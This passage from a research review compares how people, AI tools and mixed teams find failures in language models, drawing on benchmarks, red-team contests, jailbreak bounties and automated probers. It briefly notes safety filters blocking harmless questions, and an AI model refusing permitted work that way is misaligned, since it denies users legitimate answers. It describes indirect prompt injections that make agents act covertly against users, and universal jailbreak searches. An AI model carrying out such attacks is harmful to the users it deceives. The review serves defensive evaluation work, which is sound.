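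Many people got the question wrong too. Wunderlich had a polling company put it to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive", which was still better than 48 of the 53 models tested. Some of the others were probably clicking through without much thought, but a question that more than a quarter of people get wrong is a doubtful example of something any human knows.

Li and colleagues tested seven models on six phrasings of the question, comparing the probability of "walk" with that of "drive". Six models preferred "walk" however the question was worded, with average odds ranging from about 9 to 1 to about a million to 1. Hiding or contradicting the distance moved all seven towards "drive". The need to have the car there made the models somewhat less likely to choose walking at every distance, but it should have ruled walking out. In July 2026, Wu and colleagues could still illustrate the problem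 with replies from Gemini and DeepSeek to a reworded version. In one reply, the model called the question "trickier than it sounds" and then recommended walking.

A model that passes can also start failing again when the surrounding instructions change. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly recommended driving in all 100 trials when its instructions contained only a framework for structured reasoning. When the same framework was placed inside two longer prompts, of the kind a commercial product uses, the model was right in none of 20 trials with one and six of 20 with the other. There is therefore no clear date on which models learned to answer the question, and an overseer can't safely stop using it just because a model once got it right.

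A riddle's fame can even create a new weakness, because models that have learned the answer may get an altered version wrong. In 8% of the wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam*, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle without noticing that a detail had changed.

### How much life human probing has left

People could find failures like the car wash ones with little effort. For oversight, this is more useful to know than the conclusion many sceptics drew, described in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, that AI isn't so intelligent after all. Kelly and colleagues wrote their 321 opening questions in about two months, and every newer model they tested still failed some of the finished exam. Checking an answer usually takes only a careful look at the picture.

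But the advantage people get from seeing better than models do is shrinking quickly. If the writers had kept only questions that a particular model got wrong at least once in four tries, about 113 of their 544 finished questions would have qualified against GPT-5.5, but only about 14 against GPT-6.2 Astra. The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-5.5, because the writers had used it to choose the questions, but about 98 would have qualified against GPT-5.6 Sol, which they hadn't used. So questions that were new in the summer had lost most of their effectiveness against the best model by November.

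Models have also caught up on other tests of tasks that people find manageable. ARC-AGI-3 puts models into unfamiliar games whose rules they have to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. The model scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, but 62.7% with the standard set-up, which let it carry forward only its own notes.

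People may still be able to write new questions that expose weaknesses. Old questions become less effective partly because nobody updates them, whereas a writer who could see GPT-6.2 Astra's replies might soon discover what it still gets wrong. But the decline shows that writers can no longer rely on the tricks that worked a few months earlier.

It is also doubtful how much these failures matter. Misreading a picture could be serious when a model is interpreting a medical chart or operating a computer by looking at the screen. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, argues that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy on a single try can still fail most tasks that have many steps. The arithmetic is right, since a model with 97.8% accuracy per step would fail a task with 32 independent steps more than half the time. But that failure rate comes from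 questions that the writers chose to make models fail. Ordinary steps are probably much easier, and a model working through a long task can sometimes notice and correct a mistake.

The exam offers even less evidence about unwanted behaviour, because every question has a short, objective answer and gives the model no reason to mislead anyone. It did accidentally expose one behavioural fault. Safety filters blocked Claude Opus 5.5's reply to these harmless questions in 1.6% of tries, which lowered its whole-family score from 67.4% to 63.0%. An overseer worried about excessive caution would want to look at the blocked questions first.

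A public contest may soon give better evidence on whether people can replace questions that no longer expose model weaknesses. Google has invited anyone to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong through Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The prizes are $50,000 worth of Kaggle merchandise, as Rojas reports, and entries close on 15 December 2026, so there are no results yet. A list of winning questions would show only that models still get some everyday questions wrong. To estimate how often people's attempts succeed, the organisers would also have to publish how many questions people tried without success, including those they never submitted.

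## Red-team campaigns: who finds the failures

Red-team campaigns usually record every attempt, successful or not, and who made it. They also look for unwanted behaviour, such as leaking private data or helping with a crime, so their records are closer to what overseers need.

### How a campaign runs

In a red-team campaign, an organiser recruits people, tells them what counts as a failure, gives them access to one or more models and decides which attempts succeeded. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early campaign at Anthropic that used 324 American crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Most earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Their task was to get an AI assistant to say something harmful, on almost any topic they chose. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. They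 didn't know which of several models they were talking to, and they rated their own success from 0 to 4.

Several recent campaigns have been open contests with prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one held in March and April 2025. It tested AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as buying things or opening files. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get the agents to break their rules. The contest covered 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, and the organisers hid the models' names. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes, which rewarded the number of successes, speed and being the first to break a model. AI systems judged the submissions, and participants could appeal to human experts from British and American government institutes.

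Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a three-week contest in which participants attacked AI agents through instructions hidden in emails, web pages or files that the agents read. In most scenarios, participants had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without giving its user any sign of it. A program checked the action, and an AI judge checked the agent's reply. Participants could try as often as they liked before submitting.

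In both contests the organisers had decided which failures to look for, and participants only had to find wording that caused them. Ganguli's crowdworkers had more freedom to choose, but none tried to misuse the models' ability to write code. Anthropic's staff also found kinds of failure that the crowdworkers had missed.

### A few people do most of the work

About 50 of Ganguli's crowdworkers, or 15%, made about 80% of the 38,961 attempts. These counts measure effort, not skill. Anthropic paid by the task, so workers could earn more by reusing one template with different words, and some did. Ganguli and colleagues estimated skill separately, from how harmful a reply each person got, and found that some people were particularly effective.

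Dziemian and colleagues provide a better record of success per person. Their 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The top 50 people accounted for about 88% of the attempts, and the top 50 for successes had about the same share of those. If the two groups are the same people, the averages work out as follows:

| Participants | Attempts per person | Successes per person | Attempts per success |
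|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 4,780 | 152 | 31 |
| Other 414 | 79 | 2.5 | 31 |

The leaders found about 60 times as many failures because they made about 60 times as many attempts, and their success rate was no higher than anyone else's.

They may still have been more skilled, because they may have chosen harder targets. Attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, so a person who concentrated on Claude would need 17 times as many attempts per success. The attacks that succeeded against Claude also worked more widely. When the researchers tried 44 of them on the other models, they worked between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks they had collected against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

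Some ideas were also much more productive than others. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. Four of the groups each came from a single person, and the largest worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Much of the skill in red-teaming may lie in coming up with such ideas, which the success rate per attempt hardly measures.

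Without its top 50 participants, the contest would have recorded about 1,000 successes instead of 8,648. Many successes were near-copies, so it would have lost a smaller share of the distinct weaknesses, but it might have missed some of the most general ones. A campaign with hundreds of participants can depend on a few dozen of them.

Differences in ability are easier to see when everyone faces the same tasks. In *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) analysed a ten-day contest run by HackerOne, which manages rewards for reporting security flaws, and Hack The Box, a security training company. Of 504 entrants, 217 solved at least one of the 11 tasks, and half of those solved ten or more. The last task combined several defences. The published counts imply that it was solved by 72 of the 123 entrants who had solved all ten other tasks, but by only two of the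 remaining 94, half of whom never tried it. Most active players could therefore exploit simple weaknesses, but layered defences stopped all but the top third. Those players may have been more skilled or may just have had more free time during the contest.

All of these people volunteered, and those who enjoyed it or did well probably stayed longest, so the results may overstate how well people in general find failures. Since most of them presumably had other jobs, the results may also understate what a full-time team could do.

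### What predicts success

Practice seems to help, at least at the start. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) worked with 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, who often face prejudice from employers and others. Each had 45 minutes to get a chatbot to produce stereotypes about people like them. Most struggled until their first success and then improved quickly.

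Dziemian's contest shows no such improvement for the crowd as a whole. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout. Individuals may still have learned if they moved on to harder targets as they got better.

Kim's participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful. Many drew on their own lives. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain area wanted only graduates of prestigious universities, and built an attempt around such a parent, which an outsider might not have thought to do. The study had no outsiders for comparison, so it can't show that lived experience made the attempts more successful.

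Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) did make that comparison at Google DeepMind in *STAR*. They had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations with a model, spending 1,614 hours in total. When the task was to produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, they gave half of the attempts to members of that group. Members got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations, and non-members in 29%. Members got it to break at least one rule of any kind in 41% of conversations, and non-members in 35%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

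Lived experience made a clearer difference to how people judged replies. Members of the targeted group judged that the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for non-members, and the difference came mostly from hate speech cases. This casts doubt on Kim's finding that participants more sensitive to bias had more successes. Kim's participants marked their own attempts, so the more sensitive ones may simply have counted more replies as harmful. An organiser who can recruit only a few members of an affected group might do better to have them judge replies than write probes.

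The work can also be unpleasant, which limits how much of it anyone can fairly ask people to do. Kim's participants rated their effort at 8.4 out of 10, and their distress rose sharply over the session. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20, even though they had screened out the applicants who seemed most at risk. Yet 14 participants said the 45-minute session was too short.

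More time probably helps people find less obvious failures. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six campaigns and found that crowdsourced teams, who had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, concentrated on harms that were quick to produce. Teams of subject experts explored their chosen risks in more detail, and two of the campaigns lasted six or seven months. But the experts had both more knowledge and more time, so we can't tell from these campaigns which of the two mattered.

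Marking some answers requires subject knowledge. Some of Ganguli's crowdworkers asked about weapons and drugs, and the researchers didn't know whether those workers could tell a dangerous answer from a useless one. There is even less evidence on whether language matters. Weidinger's red-teamers all lived in the United States and worked in English, Kim's study was in Korean, and neither study compared people working in different languages.

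### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests developers' safeguards, records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. For requests about biological misuse, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold rise between two models released six months apart. The experts have still succeeded against every system they tested.

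If the next model brought another 40-fold rise, an expert would need to search for about 280 hours, or seven working weeks. But the 40-fold figure comes from one pair of models, and AISI says that search times are increasing only for certain models and certain kinds of request. Davies says that on one model the team needed about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

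That contrast is good evidence that the testers haven't become worse, since they were still quick wherever the developer had invested less in protection. Davies attributes the longer searches to this investment and not to the models' greater intelligence, because scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. Dziemian and colleagues also found only a weak link between capability and resistance. The longer searches are good news for public safety, but whatever their cause, an overseer who wants to find the remaining failures has to spend the extra hours.

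Anthropic's reward programmes involved much longer searches. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added filters against information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. According to Anthropic's announcement, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 people actively took part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that they spent 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417.

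To succeed, a participant had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody got all ten, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give, and nobody got more than six at a similar level of detail to that model. So the filters let some harmful answers through, but nobody found a universal jailbreak.

A public challenge in February 2025 had a different result. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people held more than 300,000 chats in about a week, trying to pass eight levels. Anthropic's Jan Leike, quoted in The Decoder (2025), estimated that participants had spent a combined 3,700 hours or so when someone first passed all eight. By the end, one team had passed all eight with a universal jailbreak, and four teams shared $55,000 in rewards.

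These two results conflict less than they appear to. If each hour is an independent try, then by the rule of three, 4,720 hours without a success are consistent with a true rate as high as about one success per 1,600 hours. At that rate, 3,700 hours would produce about two successes. The challenges also had different questions and rules, so one may have been easier.

The 3,700 hours and AISI's seven measure different things, so comparing them would be a mistake. The first is the total time spent by all participants, including those who made no progress, while the second is the time AISI's own experts needed. The first participant to pass all eight levels had been trying for at most a week. A crowd's total hours would rise if more beginners joined, even if the safeguards stayed the same.

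Anthropic has continued to pay for such searches. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a later programme on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that offered up to $25,000, and the company now runs an ongoing *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. The higher reward may mean Anthropic expects the search to take more work, or only that it values the result more.

As in the contests, the testers in all these searches knew which failure they were looking for, so the hours they spent don't measure how long it would take to notice a weakness nobody had thought of.

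### Standards and false comfort

Feffer and colleagues argue that offering red-teaming as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater", which reassures people without protecting them much. Besides the six campaigns, they surveyed about 100 research papers and found no agreement on what red-teaming is or who should do it. Only three of the six campaigns published examples of the failures they found. None published its full costs, and none led the developer to withhold the model. Someone who hears only that a company has red-teamed its model can't tell whether crowdworkers spent half an hour per task or experts spent six months.

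Even a success rate is hard to interpret, because campaigns let different people or programs decide what counts:

| Campaign | Attempts | Successful | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 38,961 | About 35% | The red-teamer |
| Kim and colleagues | 82 | 63% | The red-teamer |
| Zou and colleagues | About 1.8 million | 3.4% | AI judges, with appeals to human experts |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 271,588 | 3.2% | Usually a program and an AI judge |

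The high rates come from the campaigns in which participants judged their own attempts, though the models and tasks differed greatly too. The rates also depend on what the organisers count as an attempt. Dziemian's participants submitted only 67,634 of their attempts for judging, and 12.8% of those succeeded, four times the rate for all attempts. Zou and colleagues report an average of 12.7% because they count user sessions.

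Independent judges often disagree as well. Ganguli and colleagues had three other people rate each of 1,000 conversations. Agreement among the raters and the original red-teamers was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. A modest change in success rate between campaigns may therefore reflect a change of judges.

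The people who run red-team campaigns accept much of this criticism. Two years before Feffer's review, Ganguli and colleagues listed who should red-team and what counts as success as open questions, and said that working in isolation had been a handicap. Weidinger and colleagues designed STAR partly to address these problems. A program gives each red-teamer a different combination of rule to break, situation and level of aggression, which spreads the attempts more evenly over the risks. Two people then judge each conversation and explain their reasons. If they strongly disagree, a third person reads both explanations and gives another verdict.

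Dziemian and colleagues aim to repeat their contest every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models. This could give overseers a more regular record of human attackers' success, but the organisers would need to include some old models each time to tell whether a change in results came from the models or the participants. The wider field still lacks common tools. Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026) write in *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* that companies have adopted generative AI faster than anyone has built the means to red-team it responsibly.

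Feffer and colleagues provide probably the best defence of red-teaming. All six campaigns exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. This is a good reason to keep running campaigns. But, as Feffer and colleagues warn, it would be false comfort to treat the end of a campaign as evidence that few failures remain.

Weidinger and colleagues offer some evidence of what red-team campaigns overlook. They compared the topics of 11,626 conversations from three campaigns (their own, Anthropic's and a 2023 contest at DEF CON) with those of 3,165 conversations in which ordinary users had flagged a model's behaviour as undesirable. Requests for advice and recommendations made up 30% of the flagged conversations but less than 1% of those from the campaigns. Images and software made up 13% of the flagged conversations and about 0.1% of those from the campaigns.

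Some of this gap is deliberate, because organisers ask red-teamers to look for serious harms, while users may flag ordinary mistakes. STAR's red-teamers also couldn't upload documents, which users of many products can do. But the gap is too large to ignore, and organisers could narrow it with little effort by choosing some topics from the conversations that users flag.

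## Comparisons of people, AI systems and mixed teams as question writers

AI systems can try far more probes than people, so they might find failures that red-team campaigns miss. The earliest studies gave human testers AI help and measured how much faster the testers found failures.

### Tools that helped people probe faster

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which a character gets hurt. Contractors then tried to write injuries that the classifier would miss. A tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The contractors chose among the replacements and made sure the sentence still described an injury, since a program that only lowered the score could have removed the injury.

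Contractors needed 20 minutes on average to find a failure without the tool and 13 minutes with it. The researchers then trained the classifier on failures that people had found, including some found with the tool, and the averages rose to 44 minutes without the tool and 26 minutes with it. The tool was useful against both classifiers, but retraining slowed the contractors more than the tool sped them up. Finding a failure in the retrained classifier with the tool took longer (26 minutes) than finding one in the original by hand (20 minutes).

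Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Models in the Loop*, gave crowdworkers an AI assistant that wrote whole questions. Each worker highlighted an answer in a Wikipedia passage, and the assistant suggested a question for it, which the worker could accept, edit or reject. A separate reading-comprehension model then tried to answer the question, and three other workers checked it. The researchers randomly assigned workers to different versions of the setup, so the comparison is cleaner than most.

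| How people wrote their questions | Questions that exposed a confirmed failure | Confirmed failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, not trying to fool the model | 0.63% | 0.31 |
| Alone, with a bonus for fooling it | 1.86% | 0.74 |
| With the assistant's likeliest suggestions | 0.62% | 0.41 |
| With the suggestions the model answered worst | 4.02% | 2.05 |

The assistant's most likely suggestions saved people time but exposed no more failures per question. The large gain came from testing the suggestions on the target model first and showing people the ones it answered worst. People who got these suggestions found nearly three times as many failures per hour as people paid to fool the model without the assistant.

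The extra failures may have been rather shallow, though. Bartolo and colleagues also used each set of questions to train new models. On three hard reading tests, models trained on the questions in the last row did about as well as models trained on ordinary questions, and clearly worse than models trained on questions that people had written to fool the target. (In other versions of the experiment, questions written with an assistant made better training data.)

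*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) reported the biggest speed-up. Its tool, AdaTest, made users 5 to 10 times more effective at finding bugs across eight tasks. A language model proposes tests, and the user checks them, sorts them into topics and steers the model towards better ones.

*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes a later version of AdaTest and an audit of a model that labels sentences as positive or negative. The auditor created a topic for professions and, within it, one for sanitation work. The model failed four of the six sanitation tests because it treated sanitation jobs as negative. An AI system could easily have written those six sentences, but somebody had to suspect that the model treated certain jobs as negative and decide that this was a fault. Unlike the original AdaTest, the later version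 also let auditors mark a result as "Not sure".

### People who automated their attempts

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compares manual and automated attacks using 400 days of records from Crucible, a website where anyone can try to make protected AI models reveal secrets or break other rules. The records cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges. People who used some automation solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, while people who worked only by hand solved 47.6%.

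Automation did better on 25 of the 30 challenges, so the gap doesn't just reflect which challenges people chose. But people also chose their own method, and those who could write a program to attack a model were probably more skilled or more determined than the rest. The researchers had to identify automation from the logs alone. They labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used a classifier and two language models to label the rest. Anyone who gave up after a few tries therefore counted as manual, which further skews the comparison.

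Much of the advantage of automated sessions must come from the number of attempts, since they averaged 472.5 and manual sessions averaged 8.0. About 2% of attempts across the website succeeded. At that rate, a session of eight attempts would succeed at least once about 15% of the time, and a session of 472 almost always would. The actual gap between manual and automated sessions was far smaller, which suggests that people working by hand aimed their attempts better.

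When people succeeded by hand, they were also quicker, taking a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automation. Mulla and colleagues attribute this to human intuition on creative challenges, but they warn that people don't automate challenges they can solve in two minutes. The intuition explanation also doesn't fit very well with their breakdown by type of challenge. Manual solvers were faster by a median of 13 minutes on challenges that called for systematic exploration, where one would expect a program to be faster.

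People who combined manual and automated sessions on the same challenge solved 63.1%, while people who only automated solved 76.9%. This is weak evidence against mixing the two methods, because many people who switched had presumably got stuck with their first method.

Participants presumably wrote most of the automation on Crucible for specific challenges, but developers can also train a model to do the whole job of making other models fail. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that one such model, trained by OpenAI, succeeded in more scenarios from Dziemian's contest than human participants had. This result comes from one contest, so it doesn't show that the model is better everywhere.

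### How an automated prober works

Most automated probers work in a loop. The prober writes a probe, sends it to the target model, reads the reply and revises the probe accordingly. A scoring rule determines whether the reply counts as a failure. The prober stores successful probes that differ from those it already has, and uses this record when it writes the next probe.

*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) used such a loop to test whether models understood the difference between easy and hard versions of computing problems or merely recognised the textbook wording. The test covered 12 such pairs. In one pair, the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. A program can do this quickly with two colours, but nobody knows a method for three colours that is fast in every case.

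Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each problem, for example as a practical task, without naming the textbook version. Software then ran a trusted solution on every example in the rewritten problem to check that the answers hadn't changed, and a model from another company scored the text for clarity and faithfulness. Four target models then tried to write a program that solved the rewritten problem. If any succeeded, the checking model described the shortcut they had used, and Gemini rewrote the problem to remove it. The loop stopped when each of the four had failed at least one version, or after ten rounds.

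The checks matter because the easiest way to make a model fail a problem is to introduce an error into the problem. An automated prober without checks would actively search for wrong answer keys, which exam makers introduce by accident.

Sayeedi and colleagues then tested 12 other models. Accuracy fell from 86.0% with the original wording to 56.4% with the final wording on the easy versions, and from 61.4% to 41.9% on the hard versions. None of the 12 had been used in the loop, so the drop wasn't just due to quirks of the four target models, although some of the 12 were closely related to those four.

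Three students read a sample of 480 rewritten problems and found, by majority vote, that 4.2% changed the task or introduced an error. The researchers removed those 20, but if the rate was the same among the unread problems, about 70 faulty ones remain. On the hard versions, about a fifth of the failed test cases came from malformed or cut-off code, so those failures are weak evidence about whether the model understood the problem.

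### Success against variety

An automated prober that is rewarded only for making a model fail tends to find one trick that works and repeat it. Suppose one prober makes 1,000 attempts and 40% succeed, all by the same trick. It has found 400 failures but only one weakness. Suppose another also makes 1,000 attempts and only 5% succeed, but its 50 failures are spread at random over 30 weaknesses. It would find about 24 of them. Comparing the two by success rate alone would make the first prober look eight times better, even though it found far fewer weaknesses.

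Bartolo and colleagues made their assistant's word choice more random because the usual setting produced questions that were too alike. Another way to increase variety is to generate many probes, group the similar ones and keep one from each group. This usually lowers the success rate somewhat, since it discards near-copies of the probes that worked best.

People can also supply the variety. In human campaigns a few people produce most of the successes, so it might help to have AI generate variations on their ideas. Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) did this for image generators in *From Seed to Harvest*. They started with 1,000 prompts from a public competition where people looked for harmless-sounding requests that produce unsafe or biased images. "Friday prayers", for example, produced only pictures of Muslims. The researchers identified seven strategies from the participants' notes,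 such as being vague, changing the place, or asking for something to be left out, which models often include anyway.

Four language models then wrote variations on each human prompt, or "seed", using each strategy. From every 20 variations, the researchers kept the four that differed most from one another, for a total of 27,650 new prompts. The computing took about 12 hours, whereas the competition had taken months. To see what the seeds and the strategies each contributed, the researchers also had the language models write about 1,000 prompts from seeds alone and about 1,000 from strategies alone. Three automatic detectors judged the pictures.

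| Who wrote the prompts | Flagged by nudity detector | Flagged by Stable Diffusion's filter | Flagged by broad detector | Places named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 15% | 18% | 58 |
| AI, from human seeds | 40% | 3% | 17% | 186 |
| AI, from strategies | 51% | 2% | 12% | 130 |
| AI, from seeds and strategies | 31% | 36% | 12% | 535 |

Quaye and colleagues describe the full method's success as comparable to people's, which is fair for the average of the three detectors. But the detector that covers violence, hate and bias flagged about a third fewer pictures than it had for people's prompts. The detector that flagged more was Stable Diffusion's filter, which looks almost entirely for sexual content. The comparison somewhat favours people, because participants chose which pictures to submit.

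The gain in variety comes partly from size, since 27,650 prompts will name more places than 1,000. Even so, the 1,000 or so prompts that AI wrote from seeds alone named three times as many places as the prompts people wrote. But a prompt that names a new place doesn't necessarily expose a new weakness, and one of the seven strategies told the models to change the place. In *Bridging the Scale Gap*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2026) repeated the work with three existing sets of prompts. Coverage of places and groups of people rose about 20-fold on average, and success was again comparable to that of people's prompts.

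If the people who wrote the seeds all overlooked some kind of failure, the expanded set probably won't test for it either. Quaye and colleagues make this point, and add that language models trained mostly on English may use stereotypes when writing about unfamiliar cultures.

### Questions with one false detail

AI-written questions can also separate models that look nearly equal. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash write multiple-choice questions from BBC News articles published the same day. They then put the questions to chatbots that could search the web. For four days they also had Gemini write questions that each contained one small false detail and offered "Insufficient information to answer" as an option. For example, one article reported a figure from the Center for Progressive Reform, but the question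 asked for the Heritage Foundation's figure.

The four models in this test scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions and between 19% and 70% with the false details, so the gap between best and worst grew from 8 to 51 percentage points. Suzgun and colleagues also checked how often each model noticed the false detail.

| Model | Right answers despite the false detail | False details noticed |
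|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

Questions with a false detail were about 12 times as informative as ordinary ones for telling Grok 4 from GPT-5. If an overseer initially thinks a set of answers is equally likely to have come from either model, an ordinary question has an expected information gain of about 0.016 bits, and a question with a false detail about 0.20 bits.

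The second column also shows that Claude 4.5 Sonnet identified most of the false details but often chose a wrong option anyway, whereas Grok 4 often found the right answer without mentioning the error. The scores alone would not have shown these two weaknesses, which a developer would fix differently. Suzgun and colleagues found them by reading the models' reasoning as well as marking the answers.

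These results come from 100 English questions per model and one method of making the false details. The researchers call the results suggestive and don't treat them as a measure of how the chatbots perform in everyday use. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions, but the researchers chose the weakness to test, which was whether chatbots would accept a false premise.

### Models that question other models

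AI systems have more freedom as interrogators. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) had one model question another, using questions it wrote itself, and decide whether it was talking to a copy of itself or to a different model imitating it. Nine models played 2,160 games, covering every combination.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best interrogator, with 81% of its verdicts right, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 77%. The weakest models did no better than guessing. GPT-5.4 was by far the best imitator and was near the top of general rankings, but as an interrogator it was right only 55% of the time. An overseer therefore can't assume that the most capable model will also be the best interrogator.

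Good interrogators were more accurate when they could ask more questions. When Gemini imitated Claude Opus, Claude gave the right verdict 40% of the time after one question and 90% once it could ask three or more. Gemini fooled Ministral 8B, a small model, no matter how many questions Ministral asked.

The models also asked harder questions than people do. Mitropolsky and colleagues found that 63% of the models' games included at least one question about mathematics, science, coding, logic or facts. In human Turing tests, only about 3% of conversations touched on logic or mathematics. But 89% of the models' games included questions about identity or style, such as asking the other model how it would normally format an answer. When the researchers banned these questions, most results stayed similar, but Claude Opus's verdicts changed noticeably.

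AI systems can also interpret the answers to people's questions more accurately than the people who asked them. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave language models 557 pairs of conversations from the 2025 Turing test and asked which of the two witnesses was human. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time and GPT-5.5 76%, compared with 55% for the people who had held the conversations. Those people's questions had therefore drawn out enough evidence for a much better verdict, as players' questions had in the detective game *RogueAI*. The best AI judges did have an advantage, because they were newer than the witnesses and may have seen similar text in training. Several smaller or older models did no better than chance.

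### Whether AI probers share the target's blind spots

AI systems learn from much of the same text, often by similar methods, so one model may neither write a probe for another's fault nor detect the fault in a reply. Adding more AI probers may not help. Two probers that each miss 30% of a model's faults would together miss 9% if their misses were independent, but still 30% if they missed the same faults.

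The Turing-test transcripts contain some evidence for this worry. When the witness was told to play a shy young person, Claude Opus's accuracy fell from 96% to 59% and GPT-5.5's from 93% to 58%, a similar drop even though the two models come from different companies. People were less accurate than either model, falling from 69% to 40%, so replacing the AI judges with human ones would have lowered accuracy further. The persona did not affect GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on the statistics of word choice. But GPTZero identified the 1960s chatbot ELIZA only 59% of the time, while both language models identified it every time. An overseer would do better to combine different kinds of checker than to add more of the same kind.

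Automatic checks missed errors in other studies too. The 20 faulty rewrites that the students found had already passed the software checks and the checking model. Li and colleagues' AI judge made the mistake it was supposed to detect, and marked nearly all correct answers to altered questions as wrong.

However, a prober often doesn't need to see the weakness for itself. Gemini 3 Flash had the news article and knew which detail it had changed, so it could write a question that it might well have answered wrongly without that information. Gemini 3 Pro, a closely related model, answered 45% of these questions wrongly. (It still caught more of the false details than any other model, perhaps because the two are related, but one comparison is too little to go on.) Bartolo's assistant didn't need insight into the reading model either, because the researchers asked the model each question and checked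 which ones it got wrong.

Shared blind spots are probably a minor problem when an outside source, such as a text or a program, settles the right answer. They become serious when an AI system has to judge the reply unaided, and more serious when nobody has suggested the weakness, because trial and error can't reveal a failure that the scoring rule doesn't count.

The other half of the objection is that AI probers can't decide what counts as a fault. CSET's researchers made a version of this argument after DEF CON in 2024, saying that automation suits exercises with clear bounds, but that what counts as a failure or a harm is often subjective and uncertain. For example, none of the three detectors was built to tell that a "Friday prayers" picture of people praying is a stereotype, and reasonable people might disagree about whether it is one.

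This now looks dated as a claim about what AI systems can do. AdaTest already suggested topics as well as tests. The interrogating models chose their own lines of questioning, Sayeedi's prober had to invent and name a new strategy when it got stuck, and AI auditing agents now investigate models with planted flaws. But people still set the goal in each case. AI systems may come to propose faults that nobody had considered. Whether a behaviour is acceptable, however, depends partly on what people want from the model, and an overseer who left that decision to another model would also need a way to check its judgement.

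### Which tasks people kept

The designs differ a good deal in how they divide up the four steps of probing:

| Design | Deciding what to look for | Writing the probe | Settling what counts as a failure | Following up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | People | People, with suggested words | People | People, guided by a score |
| Bartolo and colleagues | People | AI, with human edits | People | Nobody |
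| AdaTest | People, with suggested topics | AI | People | AI, steered by people |
| Automated attempts on Crucible | People | Programs that people set up | A program | Programs and people |
| Quaye and colleagues | People | AI, from human seeds | Automatic detectors | Nobody |
| Suzgun and colleagues | People | AI | AI, from a news article | People, with AI help |
| Sayeedi and colleagues | People | AI | A program that people had checked | AI |
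| Mitropolsky and colleagues | AI, within a set goal | AI | The rules of the game | AI |

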